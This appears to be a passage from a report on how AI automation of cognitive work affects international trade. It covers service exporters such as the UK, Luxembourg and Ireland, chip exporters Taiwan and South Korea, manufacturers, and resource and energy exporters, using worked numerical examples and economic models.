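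The tax might shift more work to AI than to American workers. In the earlier support-request example, each request cost $10 in Ohio and $4.50 in Manila. A 25% tax would raise the Manila cost to about $5.63, still far below Ohio's but above the $5.50 cost of an AI agent that fails at half of all requests. A company could then save money by switching from Manila to the AI agent. The call-centre bill is less likely to have this effect, because it would also let callers refuse to deal with AI.

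If either became law and Philippine exports then fell, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall AI caused. Comparing exports to American clients with exports to clients in Britain or Australia, whom the American rules would not affect, would give a better idea of AI's effect than total exports would.

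## Do rich exporters of finance, software and professional services gain or lose?

Most foreign clients of Indian and Philippine outsourcing firms are in rich countries, several of which also export a lot of services. A London lawyer and a Manila call-centre worker both serve foreign customers from a computer, but the lawyer's clients also pay for a licence to practise and a firm's reputation, which AI can't supply just by doing the work well.

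### What the five countries sell

The figures in the table are for 2025, except those for the UK, which are for 2024.

| Country | Service exports, % of GDP | Services surplus, % of GDP | Important exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 1 | Business services, finance, intellectual property |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 6 | Finance, professional services |
| Singapore | 70 | 6 | Transport, finance |
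| Ireland | 79 | 4 | Computer services |
| Luxembourg | about 160 | about 33 | Services for investment funds |

A country's potential loss from lower prices depends on its surplus, not its total exports. Exports can exceed GDP because they include services that exporters buy abroad and pass on. Luxembourg exported €106.4 billion of services in the first nine months of 2025 and imported €85.1 billion, a surplus of €21.3 billion, according to STATEC's *Balance of payments of Luxembourg during the first three quarters of 2025*. CEIC's *Luxembourg Nominal GDP* puts GDP at $23–25 billion a quarter, or roughly €66 billion over nine months.

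The United States exports far more services than the other four. In 2025 it exported $1,237.9 billion of services and imported $910.2 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026). But its GDP was $30.77 trillion, according to Trading Economics' *United States*, so even a large fall in export prices would cost it little. Exports of "other business services", such as consulting and research, were $284.1 billion, according to official figures in FRED's *Exports of Services*. If their price halved, the United States would lose less than 0.5% of GDP.

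The UK exported £507.8 billion of services in 2024, according to the government's *Trade and investment core statistics book*. Finance accounted for £122.7 billion of this, and its £92.6 billion surplus was half of the UK's services surplus, according to The Global City (2025), which promotes London as a financial centre.

Singapore depends less on office work than its reputation suggests. Transport makes up 32% of its service exports and finance 13%, according to SingStat's *Singapore's Trade*. Its imports of computer, telecommunications and management services exceed its exports of them by about 3% of GDP, so it would gain about 1.6% of GDP if the price of these services halved. But it has a surplus in financial services of about 6% of GDP, so it would lose that gain if their price fell by a quarter.

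Ireland's figures are the hardest to interpret. The CSO's *International Accounts Q4 2025* puts its service exports at €138 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and its service imports at €130 billion. Much of this money passes through the Irish subsidiaries of American companies. In 2024, Ireland bought €163 billion more in services from the United States than it sold there, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland has large trade deficit with US, new CSO figures show* (2025). A statistics official told the newspaper that drug companies, for example, export medicines from Ireland and pay royalties on them to the United States. GDP rose by 12% in 2025, but domestic demand, adjusted to remove distortions from multinationals, rose by just under 5%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ireland's GDP rises by 12% despite year of economic shocks*.

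### What AI can and cannot copy

Clients pay partly for expert labour, such as researching the law, writing code or valuing a company, which AI can imitate. Other income comes from things AI can't copy directly. A fund needs a regulator's authorisation. A client may trust a bank that has handled its affairs for twenty years. The owner of a drug patent can charge for its use even if a rival could have made the same drug. Some companies earn their profits in a country mainly because they pay less tax there.

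FRED data show that the United States earned $195.3 billion from intellectual property in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Intellectual property made up 28% of American service exports to the EU in 2023, according to AmCham EU's *Transatlantic Economy 2026* (2026).

Fund administration in Luxembourg combines both kinds of income. The administrator values the fund's shares, keeps the list of investors, checks their identities and reports to regulators. Suppose a fund with €1 billion in assets pays €1 million a year for this. Of that, €600,000 goes to wages, and the firm keeps €400,000 as its reward for its licence, its reputation and its legal responsibility for errors. AI then cuts the cost of the work to €120,000, with €70,000 going to people in Luxembourg and €50,000 to a foreign AI supplier. The table assumes, for illustration, that the government takes 40% of wages and 24% of the firm's reward.

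| Thousand euros a year | Before AI | With AI, fee falls | With AI, fee stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 1,000 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 70 | 70 |
| Payment for foreign AI | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Reward for licence, reputation and responsibility | 400 | 400 | 880 |
| Tax revenue | 336 | 124 | 239 |

If competition from rival administrators lowers the fee, the firm earns as much as before from its licence and reputation, but Luxembourg's export revenue falls by almost half. If the fee stays the same, the firm's owners keep nearly all of the saving. Wages fall by 88% in both cases.

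Luxembourg's exports of financial services rose by 5.7% in 2025, mainly because the average assets of Luxembourg's investment funds grew by 10%, according to the Banque centrale du Luxembourg's *Balance of payments of Luxembourg in 2025* (2026). Fund fees therefore seem to depend partly on the funds' assets, not only on hours worked, so a firm that saves labour might keep its fee for a while. But exports grew more slowly than assets, so earnings per euro of assets fell by about 4%. That could be a sign of price competition, although the export figure also includes banking.

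AI could reduce London's income from legal services even if English law remains as valuable to clients as it is now. Many foreign companies choose English law for their contracts, and AI can't replace an English judge. But London earns most of its legal income from lawyers' hours, not court fees. An AI system in New York could draft the same contract under English law, and the client could still rely on English courts. London would then earn less unless its lawyers could charge for their reputation or for taking responsibility.

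AI can also reduce the value of other assets without copying them. A company that can have an AI agent write its accounting software may stop paying to license someone else's. Clients often choose a famous consultancy because they can't judge the advice, and an AI system that checked it would make the name matter less. A country's tax advantages also depend on other governments' rules. Patents and regulators' licences look safest as long as the law doesn't change.

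### Why the United States is different

The United States sells the AI that competes with other countries' cognitive work. Suppose a Brazilian company stops paying a London consultancy $100 for a report and pays an American AI company $30 instead. Britain loses $100 in exports, the United States gains $30, and the Brazilian company saves $70. If the AI costs $10 to run, the other $20 is the AI company's profit. How much the AI company can charge depends on competition and on the supplier share, as in Levy Yeyati's bargaining model.

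The consultancy could also use the AI itself and keep its client. It would then pay the American company, and that payment would be a new import for Britain. When an American consultancy does the same, the payment stays in the United States.

American trade statistics have no separate category for AI and count AI sales under several others. Exports of telecommunications, computer and information services reached $90.8 billion in 2024, up 16% in a year, according to FRED. Many American companies also sell through subsidiaries abroad, whose sales don't count as American exports. These subsidiaries sold $2.2 trillion of services in 2023, about twice the value of American service exports, according to AmCham EU. The $90.8 billion and $2.2 trillion totals both cover far more than AI and cloud computing, and only part of the subsidiaries' revenue returns to the United States as profit.

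AI sales could become very large by comparison. The combined GDP of all countries other than the US is roughly $85 trillion. If those countries spent 1% of that on American AI, the total would be $850 billion a year, equal to 2.8% of US GDP and more than two-thirds of current US service exports. Some of that money would go abroad, because AI companies pay for Taiwanese chips and for data centres in other countries.

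Ireland might get a small share of this revenue. *Ireland Current Account Surplus Rises in Q2* (Taborda, 2026) reports that its service exports rose by €9.7 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of computer services, while its imports rose by €18.4 billion, mainly because of royalties. One would expect this if American technology companies sold more to Europe through Ireland and sent much of the money home, although drug companies' royalties could explain part of it. Ireland keeps the wages of the subsidiaries' staff and the tax on their profits.

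### The case that these countries gain most

Rich service exporters such as Luxembourg and Singapore have some of the highest AI exposure scores in the world. They also do a great deal of cognitive work for their own people, and most of the savings from automating that work stay in the country.

As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the services surplus in both the UK and Luxembourg pays for work AI can do, and that the price of this work halves. The UK would lose 1.6% of GDP and Luxembourg about 8%. Now suppose also that wages for cognitive work equal 30% of GDP in both countries, and that AI saves half of this labour. If all the displaced workers found equally valuable jobs, the UK would have a net gain of about 13% of GDP and Luxembourg about 7%. To break even, the UK would need only 11% of these workers to find such jobs, but Luxembourg would need 55%. The UK, at least, is in a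 much better position than an offshoring hub with few other industries.

These countries might also export more. In Ide and Talamas's model, advanced AI increases rich countries' exports of problem-solving. In *How AI is transforming the Irish Labour Market*, Ireland's Expert Group on Future Skills Needs sees "considerable upside potential" for growth because Irish companies are adopting AI quickly. It reports that AI jobs and the use of AI in Ireland have more than doubled since 2023. But early adoption gives a country only a temporary lead if its competitors can rent the same systems. Barriers to trade in services also remain high, according to the OECD, so a law firm or an insurer that becomes more productive can't always sell more abroad.

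### The case that they lose most

The people who do this work earn high wages and pay a lot of tax. In the UK, finance and related professions employ almost 2.5 million people, 7.5% of all workers, according to TheCityUK's *Financial and related professional services industry continues to drive UK prosperity*. About two-thirds of these jobs are outside London, in cities such as Birmingham, Edinburgh and Manchester, so job losses would affect much of the country.

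Ireland has the most detailed official assessment of the risk. Its Department of Finance estimated in 2024 that 63% of employment was relatively exposed to AI, one of the highest shares in the world (Hrynczuk, 2026, *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland*). In February 2026, the department reported early signs that AI might be affecting employment, especially among young workers and in highly digitised industries (Department of Finance, 2026).

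Employment in the sectors most at risk from AI, including technology and finance, grew by about 4% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 6.25% in low-risk sectors, according to Reuters. The number of workers aged 15 to 29 in the at-risk sectors fell by 1%. Technology companies were also recovering from a pandemic hiring boom, which could explain much of the difference in growth. The fall among young workers is somewhat stronger evidence of an AI effect, although a hiring freeze for any other reason would also affect them most.

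According to Chronicle.lu, employment in information and communications technology in Luxembourg fell in 2025 for the first time since 2003, after growing by about 4% a year on average. This is only one year of decline.

Tax revenue could fall faster than national income because governments often tax wages more heavily than profits. In the fund example, if the administrator keeps its fee unchanged, Luxembourg's income from the contract falls by 5%, but its tax revenue from the contract falls by 29%. If the firm's owners live abroad, the extra profit also leaves the country, and Luxembourg keeps only the tax on it. Displaced staff would pay some tax in their next jobs, though less if those jobs paid worse.

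Luxembourg's budget is already under pressure. Recent revenue growth came from strong results in finance and a rising share of income going to workers. The IMF (2026) expects both to weaken and describes the tax base as concentrated. Automation would reduce the workers' share further. Many of the affected workers live in France, Belgium or Germany, so some of the drop in spending would happen there, but Luxembourg would lose the income tax it collects on their wages.

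Some of Luxembourg's revenue doesn't depend on wages. It charges many funds an annual tax of up to 0.05% of their assets. At that rate, the fund in the example would pay €500,000 a year, more than all the tax revenue in the table, whether people or AI systems kept its records. Ireland similarly collects a lot of corporation tax from a few American companies. If AI turned wages into profits at these companies, Irish tax revenue could rise. But the companies could also move their profits to another country, which would be easier if they no longer had thousands of staff in Dublin.

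## Do manufacturing economies gain?

Factories buy much of what service exporters sell, so they save money when design, software and accounting get cheaper. Suppose an industrial pump sells for $1,000, of which $150 pays for cognitive work such as design, control software, purchasing and sales, and AI cuts that $150 to $30. If every pump maker saves the same $120, competition will probably push the price down to about $880.

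Each pump still takes as much casting, machining and assembly as before, and customers buy more pumps at the lower price. The number sold rises by 21% if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and by 7% if it is 0.5, so the industry needs more factory labour in both cases. In a call centre, by contrast, AI reduces the human time each request takes, so employment falls unless demand grows a lot.

The hypothetical manufacturing economy also gained 1.5% of GDP from cheaper imports when the price of cognitive services halved. But the saving on each pump goes to the buyer, who is often abroad. A country that exports nearly all its pumps gains from them mainly if its factories' wages or profits rise, which depends on how easily other countries could do the same work.

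### Makers of AI hardware

Taiwan and South Korea have already gained a great deal, mostly because technology companies are building data centres. The table compares the latest month with the same month of 2025, using figures from Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). The 2025 values are calculated from the reported growth rates.

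| Billion dollars | South Korea, Nov 2025 | South Korea, Nov 2026 | Taiwan, Oct 2025 | Taiwan, Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 60.8 | 121.6 | 60.9 | 96.8 |
| Imports | 51.3 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 68.9 |
| Surplus | 9.5 | 48.6 | 21.6 | 27.9 |

South Korea's chip exports rose from about $17 billion to $63 billion, accounting for three quarters of the increase in its total exports, while its car exports fell by 2.8%. In Taiwan, two categories of technology products made up 83% of exports. South Korea's exports for 2026 have passed $1 trillion for the first time (구, 2026, *한은, 수출 1조달러 달성에 올해 성장률 3.9%·내년 4.1%로 대폭 상향*), and Taiwan's could exceed $900 billion (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*).

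Taiwan's imports rose by 82 cents for every extra dollar it exported, compared with 36 cents in South Korea. Taiwan probably needs more imported parts because it assembles servers as well as making chips. Some of the imports may be machinery for new chip plants, which would add to later income.

Taiwan's real GDP is nevertheless growing much faster than South Korea's. Taiwan's statistics agency forecasts growth of 13.28% in 2026 and 6.51% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). The Bank of Korea forecasts 3.9% and 4.1% for South Korea.

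Real GDP understates South Korea's gain because it leaves out the benefit of higher export prices. Computers, electronics and optical goods made up an average of 7.5% of South Korea's GDP in 2022–25 and 20.7% in the first half of 2026, as 이 (2026) reports in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*. If higher volume alone had caused this increase, real GDP would have risen by about 17%. Most of the increase must therefore have come from higher prices, especially for memory chips.

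South Korean households have so far received little of the chip industry's profits. Chip companies' operating profits will approach 700 trillion won ($520 billion) this year, more than a fifth of projected national income, according to *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee, 2026). Yet household consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter while the economy grew by 1%. The Bank of Korea's governor expects taxes, dividends and investment to spread the profits eventually. Other forecasters are less confident, and their growth estimates for 2027 go as low as Nomura's 2.9%, according to *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook* (Lee, 2026).

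### Where the money comes from

Much of the money comes from the United States. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what data centres have added to the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, with import shares of about 90% for computers and 10% for construction. On that assumption, about 1% of US GDP, or roughly $330 billion a year, goes to suppliers abroad. The spending has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%.

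The 75% is an assumption, though Furman thinks trade data point to an even higher share. In other estimates, imports also offset much of the boost. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to annualised US growth in early 2026, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

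Many other countries sell parts and equipment for AI. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a WTO list of 103 "AI-enabling" goods, which made up 12.4% of world exports in 2023, up from 11.3% in 2007. Many of these goods also have other uses, so the 12.4% is not a measure of AI trade. The data end before most of the AI boom.

Parts of Southeast Asia belong to the same supply chain. Taiwan's exports to the region rose 83.8% in the year to October 2026, to $18.5 billion, and some of these goods were presumably parts for assembly in factories there. A country that only assembles parts keeps a small share of the final price. Vietnam may be able to move into better-paid work. Moon and colleagues looked for products similar to what each country already exports, and memory chips topped the list for Vietnam. Their score does not estimate how likely Vietnam is to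 succeed.

### What happens if the spending falls

Hardware sales can fall sharply even while people use AI more than ever. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of servers and must replace a fifth of them each year. To expand by half in one year, it buys $50 billion of additional servers and $20 billion of replacements, or $70 billion in total. If it stops expanding the next year, it needs only $30 billion of replacements for its $150 billion of servers, so its orders fall by 57%.

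The Bank of Korea estimates that if American technology companies slow their spending in 2027, South Korea's chip exports could be $50–100 billion lower than expected and its growth 0.4 percentage points lower, according to 中新经纬's *韩国央行紧急警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. A harsher scenario adds weaker finance for AI companies and more competition from Chinese memory makers. In that scenario, memory prices in 2028 are 51% below the main forecast and growth that year is 2.1% instead of 3.0%, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*.

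These growth figures understate the danger because they too leave out changes in export prices. Chips earn about half of South Korea's export revenue, or around $500 billion a year. If chip prices halved and the volume stayed the same, the country would lose about $250 billion, nearly a tenth of its national income, even if real GDP did not fall. Shareholders and the government would bear most of this loss at first, since most of the gain went into profits.

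The United States is less exposed to an AI pullback because it imports so much of the equipment. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Neil Shearing, an economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, thinks equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea are more likely to suffer.

### Engineering inside machines and cars

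Germany and Japan sell machines and cars that require a lot of engineering. AI makes this engineering cheaper for their companies, but also for rivals in China.

In the invented example below, a German and a Chinese company each design a machine tool and sell 200 of them. The German company spends €40 million on engineering. The Chinese company spends €60 million because its engineers, though paid less, have less experience and need many more attempts, but its factory is cheaper to run. AI then cuts both companies' engineering costs by 80%.

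| Cost per machine | German company | Chinese company | German company with AI | Chinese company with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | €200,000 | €300,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Production | €250,000 | €200,000 | €250,000 | €200,000 |
| Total | €450,000 | €500,000 | €290,000 | €260,000 |

The German company loses its lead even though AI helps both companies equally and its engineers are still better. Engineering has become a small part of the cost, so cheaper production now matters more.

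The German company would have some protection. It may have decades of records on how its machines wear out, suppliers who can make parts to fine tolerances, and mechanics who can reach a customer the next morning. An AI system would not have the records unless the company shared them, and it could not do the physical work of the suppliers and mechanics. The company could also use cheap engineering to design a custom machine for each customer, which would be harder to copy than a standard model.

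China was already a close rival before AI agents could do much engineering. Moon and colleagues count a country as specialised in a product if the product makes up a larger share of that country's exports than of world exports. In 2023, China was specialised in 66 of the 103 AI-enabling goods, Japan in 64 and Germany in 61. The remaining goods were also more similar to China's existing exports than to those of any other country. The figures cover only these goods, not cars, but they suggest China needs to learn less than a newcomer would.

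Samuelson warned about this kind of progress abroad. Most countries gained from it in di Giovanni and colleagues' model, but Germany and Japan have more to lose than most because they already make these products well. Both would still save on the cognitive work they do for themselves, and Germany is as exposed to AI as the United Kingdom. They could become richer overall even if their carmakers and machine makers lost business.

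### Clothes and simple assembly

If AI automated only cognitive work, it could design a shirt and process the order, but people would still have to sew it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who would earn $150. If the shirt takes 20 minutes to sew and both work eight-hour days at the same speed, the sewing costs 13 cents in the poorer country and $6.25 in the United States. Bangladesh and Vietnam would keep this cost advantage.

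But keeping an advantage doesn't make a country richer. If office services get cheaper and people spend the savings on more clothes, clothing factories can hire more workers, who gain if they used to earn less on a farm. Sewing wages would probably rise only a little, however, because many people in poor countries could learn to sew. Cheaper design also saves a factory little if its foreign client does the designing. Bangladesh would therefore probably gain, but much less than a country whose factory skills are scarce.

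More sales may not bring many more jobs either. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat, according to Under Development, a newsletter about economic growth in poor countries. Exports per worker grew by about 8% a year, though higher prices may explain part of that.

AI Frontiers argues that AI will also make factories more expensive to set up. Garment factories are starting to need AI-guided cutting systems to compete, and electronics factories rely on machines that place components and check them with cameras. Existing exporters can pay for this equipment out of their profits, but a newcomer with cheap labour may not be able to. The article acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing. It also cites a prediction that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, but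 this seems unlikely unless sewing can be automated.

### Displaced office workers as competitors and customers

Displaced office workers could compete for factory jobs, but this would not threaten all manufacturers equally. If American wages for physical work fell by half, sewing the shirt in the United States would still cost about $3.13, or 25 times as much as in the poorer country. In the machine-tool example, the gap between German and Chinese production costs is only 25%, so a much smaller fall in German wages would close it. Former office workers could therefore help German exporters by accepting lower pay, at the expense of existing factory workers.

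Falling incomes could also reduce demand for goods. A commenter on Under Development argued from first principles that if fewer people in rich countries have jobs, sales of clothes, electronics and household appliances will fall almost in proportion. This argument leaves out that if a company saves $1 million in wages, its owners or customers have that money to spend.

But they may not spend it on the same things. If the laid-off clerks spent 3% of their income on clothes and the company's owners spend 1%, moving $1 million from the clerks to the owners reduces clothing sales from $30,000 to $10,000. The owners might invest the rest in data centres, which would help Taiwan but not Bangladesh. If the company cut its prices instead, its customers would have the money, and clothing sales might hardly change. Clothing exporters therefore do better if competition makes companies pass the savings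 from AI on to ordinary consumers.

### Can service exporters turn to factories?

For a country that loses call-centre work, factories are the obvious alternative. South Korea became rich by exporting wigs and plywood, then clothes, ships, steel and cars, and eventually chips. Companies can also learn to make better products by exporting. Under Development describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Egyptian rug workshops orders from abroad. The workshops' profits rose by 16–26%, and they began making better rugs with the same looms and materials.

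But this route has become harder because of premature deindustrialisation, a term the economist Dani Rodrik popularised. According to *Under Development*, manufacturing jobs in Britain, Sweden and Italy began to decline when average income was around $35,000 a year in today's money. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, the decline began at about $1,800. By then, factories in some of the richer countries had employed up to a third of all workers, and many who left could find jobs in services.

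Rodrik blames both technology and trade. Machines reduce the number of workers a factory needs. More productive factories abroad also lower the world price of manufactured goods, so a country whose factories have improved less loses business. Automating only cognitive work could partly reverse the second effect by making goods more expensive relative to office work. A Philippine company would then have more reason to open a factory than a call centre, but it would still have to compete with Chinese factories.

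Another problem is that factories may need far more workers than outsourcing does to bring in the same income. Suppose a Philippine clothing factory exports $12,000 of clothes per worker each year and spends half of that on imported cloth, leaving $6,000 in the country. Replacing the outsourcing industry's $40 billion a year would then take nearly 7 million clothing workers, more than three times as many people as outsourcing employs and about one in seven Filipino workers. Electronics factories might need fewer people, but they cost more to build.

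A call centre needs an office, electricity and a good internet connection. A factory also needs reliable power for heavy machines, roads that lorries can use and a port where ships do not wait for days. Its costs are lower if its suppliers are nearby, so the first factory in an area has higher costs than the hundredth. China has had decades to build all this, which may help explain why poorer Asian countries have taken over so little of its manufacturing.

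American tariffs favour the countries that already make AI hardware. The Cato Institute, a think tank that supports free trade, reports that AI equipment has entered the United States almost free of tariffs since President Trump exempted it in 2025, while tariffs on other goods have risen sharply. A 20% tariff would add $1.20 to a shirt that leaves the factory at $6. That would not bring sewing back to the United States, but a buyer who ordered from a country with a 10% tariff instead could save 60 cents, more than four times the cost of the sewing. A new exporter could therefore lose its market if the United States made a trade deal with one of its rivals.

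Few call-centre workers would want to sew shirts, since outsourcing pays much better. Younger people may have less choice. The Philippine outsourcing industry added only 80,000 jobs in 2025, down from 135,000 in 2023, according to Under Development. New factories could employ some of the young people the industry no longer hires, and AI could help factory managers fix machines or meet foreign customers' standards. But if the country starts building ports and power stations only after outsourcing jobs disappear, these young people could wait years for the factories to open.

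## Do economies that sell resources, tourism or migrant labour gain?

Countries that export copper, beach holidays or the labour of their citizens abroad sell things that AI on a computer can't produce. Their terms of trade should therefore improve as cognitive work becomes cheaper. But AI could also reduce demand for these exports by helping customers use less fuel and metal, or by leaving them with less money for holidays.

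### How a resource exporter could lose

Korinek and Stiglitz describe a world in which rich countries combine skilled labour, L, with natural resources, N, to produce everything people consume:

Y = L^γ × N^(1 − γ)

Skilled workers earn a share γ of world income and resource owners earn the rest. The equation can also represent a list of tasks, of which a fraction γ use skilled labour and the others use resources. The exporting country has only resources, which it trades for consumer goods.

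AI then finds ways to do some of the resource-using tasks with skilled labour instead, which raises γ in the model. Better route planning, for example, reduces the diesel a lorry uses. Firms adopt the new methods only if they save money, so world output grows, but resource owners get a smaller share of it.

Suppose there are 4 units of skilled labour for every unit of resources, and γ rises from 0.8 to 0.9. World output grows by 15%, but the resource owners' share halves from 20% to 10%, so their income falls by 43%. In this example, a country with both resources and skilled workers loses only if its ratio of resources to skilled workers is more than about 2.7 times the world ratio.

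For a small rise in γ, the exporter gains only if resources are extremely scarce:

N/L < e^(−1/(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.8, this means more than 148 units of skilled labour for every unit of resources.

### How it could gain

The same equation gives the opposite result if AI adds to the supply of skilled labour and leaves γ unchanged. More designers and planners then compete for the same copper, and its price rises. The table compares the two cases, with world output before AI set to 100.

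| Case | World output | Resource owners' share | Resource owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| AI replaces resources in some tasks | 115 | 10% | 11.5 |
| AI doubles the supply of skilled labour | 174 | 20% | 34.8 |
| Both | 214 | 10% | 21.4 |

Resource exporters gain if world output grows by a larger factor than their share of it shrinks. In the last row, their share halves but output more than doubles, so they gain slightly. If cognitive and physical output are strong complements, as seems likely for a very large change, the resource owners' share could even rise.

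In a version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model that fits this case better, machines take over tasks from workers while the share of tasks that use resources stays the same. Resource owners' income then rises in line with world output. If machines can replace workers perfectly, resource owners eventually receive all the gains from higher productivity.

Cognitive-only automation looks more like this version, because AI mostly replaces the work of office staff rather than materials such as copper or diesel. Even so, in 2021, before the data centre boom, Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce total demand for energy and other resources, despite the electricity that data centres use.

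### How much energy AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Its newer *World Energy Outlook* raises the 2030 figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

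The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Their consumption grew by 17% that year while total consumption grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres therefore accounted for about 8% of the total increase, and many of them do things other than AI. Air conditioning and other cooling matter much more, and will account for over 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *World Energy Outlook*.

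AI also affects energy use outside data centres, in ways that match the two sides of Korinek and Stiglitz's argument. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates that AI could save about 3% of the energy that final users consume, for example by running factories more efficiently. These effects could roughly cancel out. But the savings depend on companies adopting AI widely, and energy companies told the IEA that they lack the digital skills to do so.

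Neither estimate describes a world in which AI does most computer work. If data centres used ten times as much electricity as in 2025, they would need the equivalent of 17% of the world's current electricity use, which would greatly increase demand for fuel and metals. How likely that is is hard to say, because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

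### Gas, oil, copper and food

Countries trade little electricity over long distances, so resource exporters would benefit from AI's demand for it mainly by selling fuels and metals. Gas is the fuel most directly linked to this demand. The IEA expects that 15–27 gigawatts of gas-fired generators could be running at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, which has plenty of its own gas. Exporters such as Qatar would benefit only indirectly, if American data centres used gas that would otherwise have been exported.

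Gas prices rose sharply in 2026, but AI was not the main cause. The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its supply of liquefied natural gas, which pushed prices in Europe and Asia to their highest since the 2022–23 energy crisis, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Judging by share prices, investors also seem to expect AI to do little for energy producers in general. The IEA found that AI's demand was "simply too small" to lift the whole sector, although makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment had benefited.

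Oil exporters have less to gain, because data centres burn hardly any oil except in back-up generators. Razzouk (2026) reports in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* that world oil demand grew by only 0.7% in 2025, partly because electric cars reduced demand for petrol and diesel. AI could also reduce oil demand, by planning better delivery routes or by eliminating office jobs that people drive to. Of the main commodities, oil therefore comes closest to Korinek and Stiglitz's pessimistic case, though electric cars threaten oil demand more than AI does.

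Copper exporters are in a better position. The world used almost 28 million tonnes of refined copper in 2025, 3.7% more than in 2024, according to *Acid test* (2026), an article on the IEA's forecasts. Demand is likely to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, mainly for power grids, electric cars and data centres. Batteries, grids, and wind and solar power accounted for most of the growth in demand for copper and similar minerals in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

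Data centres also need metal for the power lines and grid upgrades that serve them. With these included, they need three to four times as much metal, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in Jardim (2026), *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*. Even a fairly small increase in demand can raise the price of copper a lot, because a new mine takes many years to open.

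The price of copper can also fall quickly. MarketWatch's *Copper's plunge could make the AI data-center buildout more painful* (2026) reports that it dropped by 5.4% on 18 November 2026, to a seven-month low of $5.66 a pound. A week later it was at a 13-month low because of possible American tariffs, falling technology shares and doubts about AI's demand for copper, according to MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026). Analysts quoted in McKay's *Copper's AI wobble is a blip as squeeze set to continue* (2026) think the fall is temporary. If the price falls by 10% and stays there, a country whose copper exports equal 15% of GDP loses 1.5% of GDP.

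Food exporters would see little change. Data centres don't add to demand for crops, and people who become richer spend only a little more on basic food. Exporters of meat, coffee and fruit might do better. A country that sells soybeans and imports software would still gain from cheaper software.

When the price of a resource rises, how much a country's people gain depends on who owns the mine or oil field. If copper exports earn an extra $1 billion and a foreign company owns the mines, the country might keep only the tax on the extra profit, which would be $350 million at a tax rate of 35%.

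### Selling computing instead of fuel

Energy-rich countries can also use their energy to run data centres at home and sell the computing to foreign customers. In 2025, the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, part of it for OpenAI, and Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company called Humain. Data travels through undersea cables, so the country doesn't need a pipeline or a tanker. This is especially useful for countries such as Iceland, which has plenty of hydroelectric and geothermal power but no power cable to other countries.

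What the country earns depends mostly on who owns the data centre. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to build, and foreign customers pay $10 billion a year to use it. In this invented example, the yearly costs are:

| Cost | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Imported chips and equipment ($30 billion, replaced every five years) | 6.00 |
| Buildings and cooling ($10 billion, lasting 20 years) | 0.50 |
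| Electricity, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.44 |
| Staff and maintenance | 0.26 |
| Total | 7.20 |

If a foreign company owns the data centre, the $2.8 billion profit goes abroad, and the host country earns about $0.7 billion from electricity, wages and maintenance. If the country could have exported the gas for $350 million instead of burning it for electricity, it gains very little by using the gas at home.

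If the country's own investment fund owns the data centre, the country earns about $3.5 billion. But the fund has to invest $40 billion, and if it could earn 7% a year on foreign shares, it would make the same $2.8 billion without building anything. The fund also takes on the risk that computing gets cheaper, and a 28% fall in the price customers pay would wipe out the profit.

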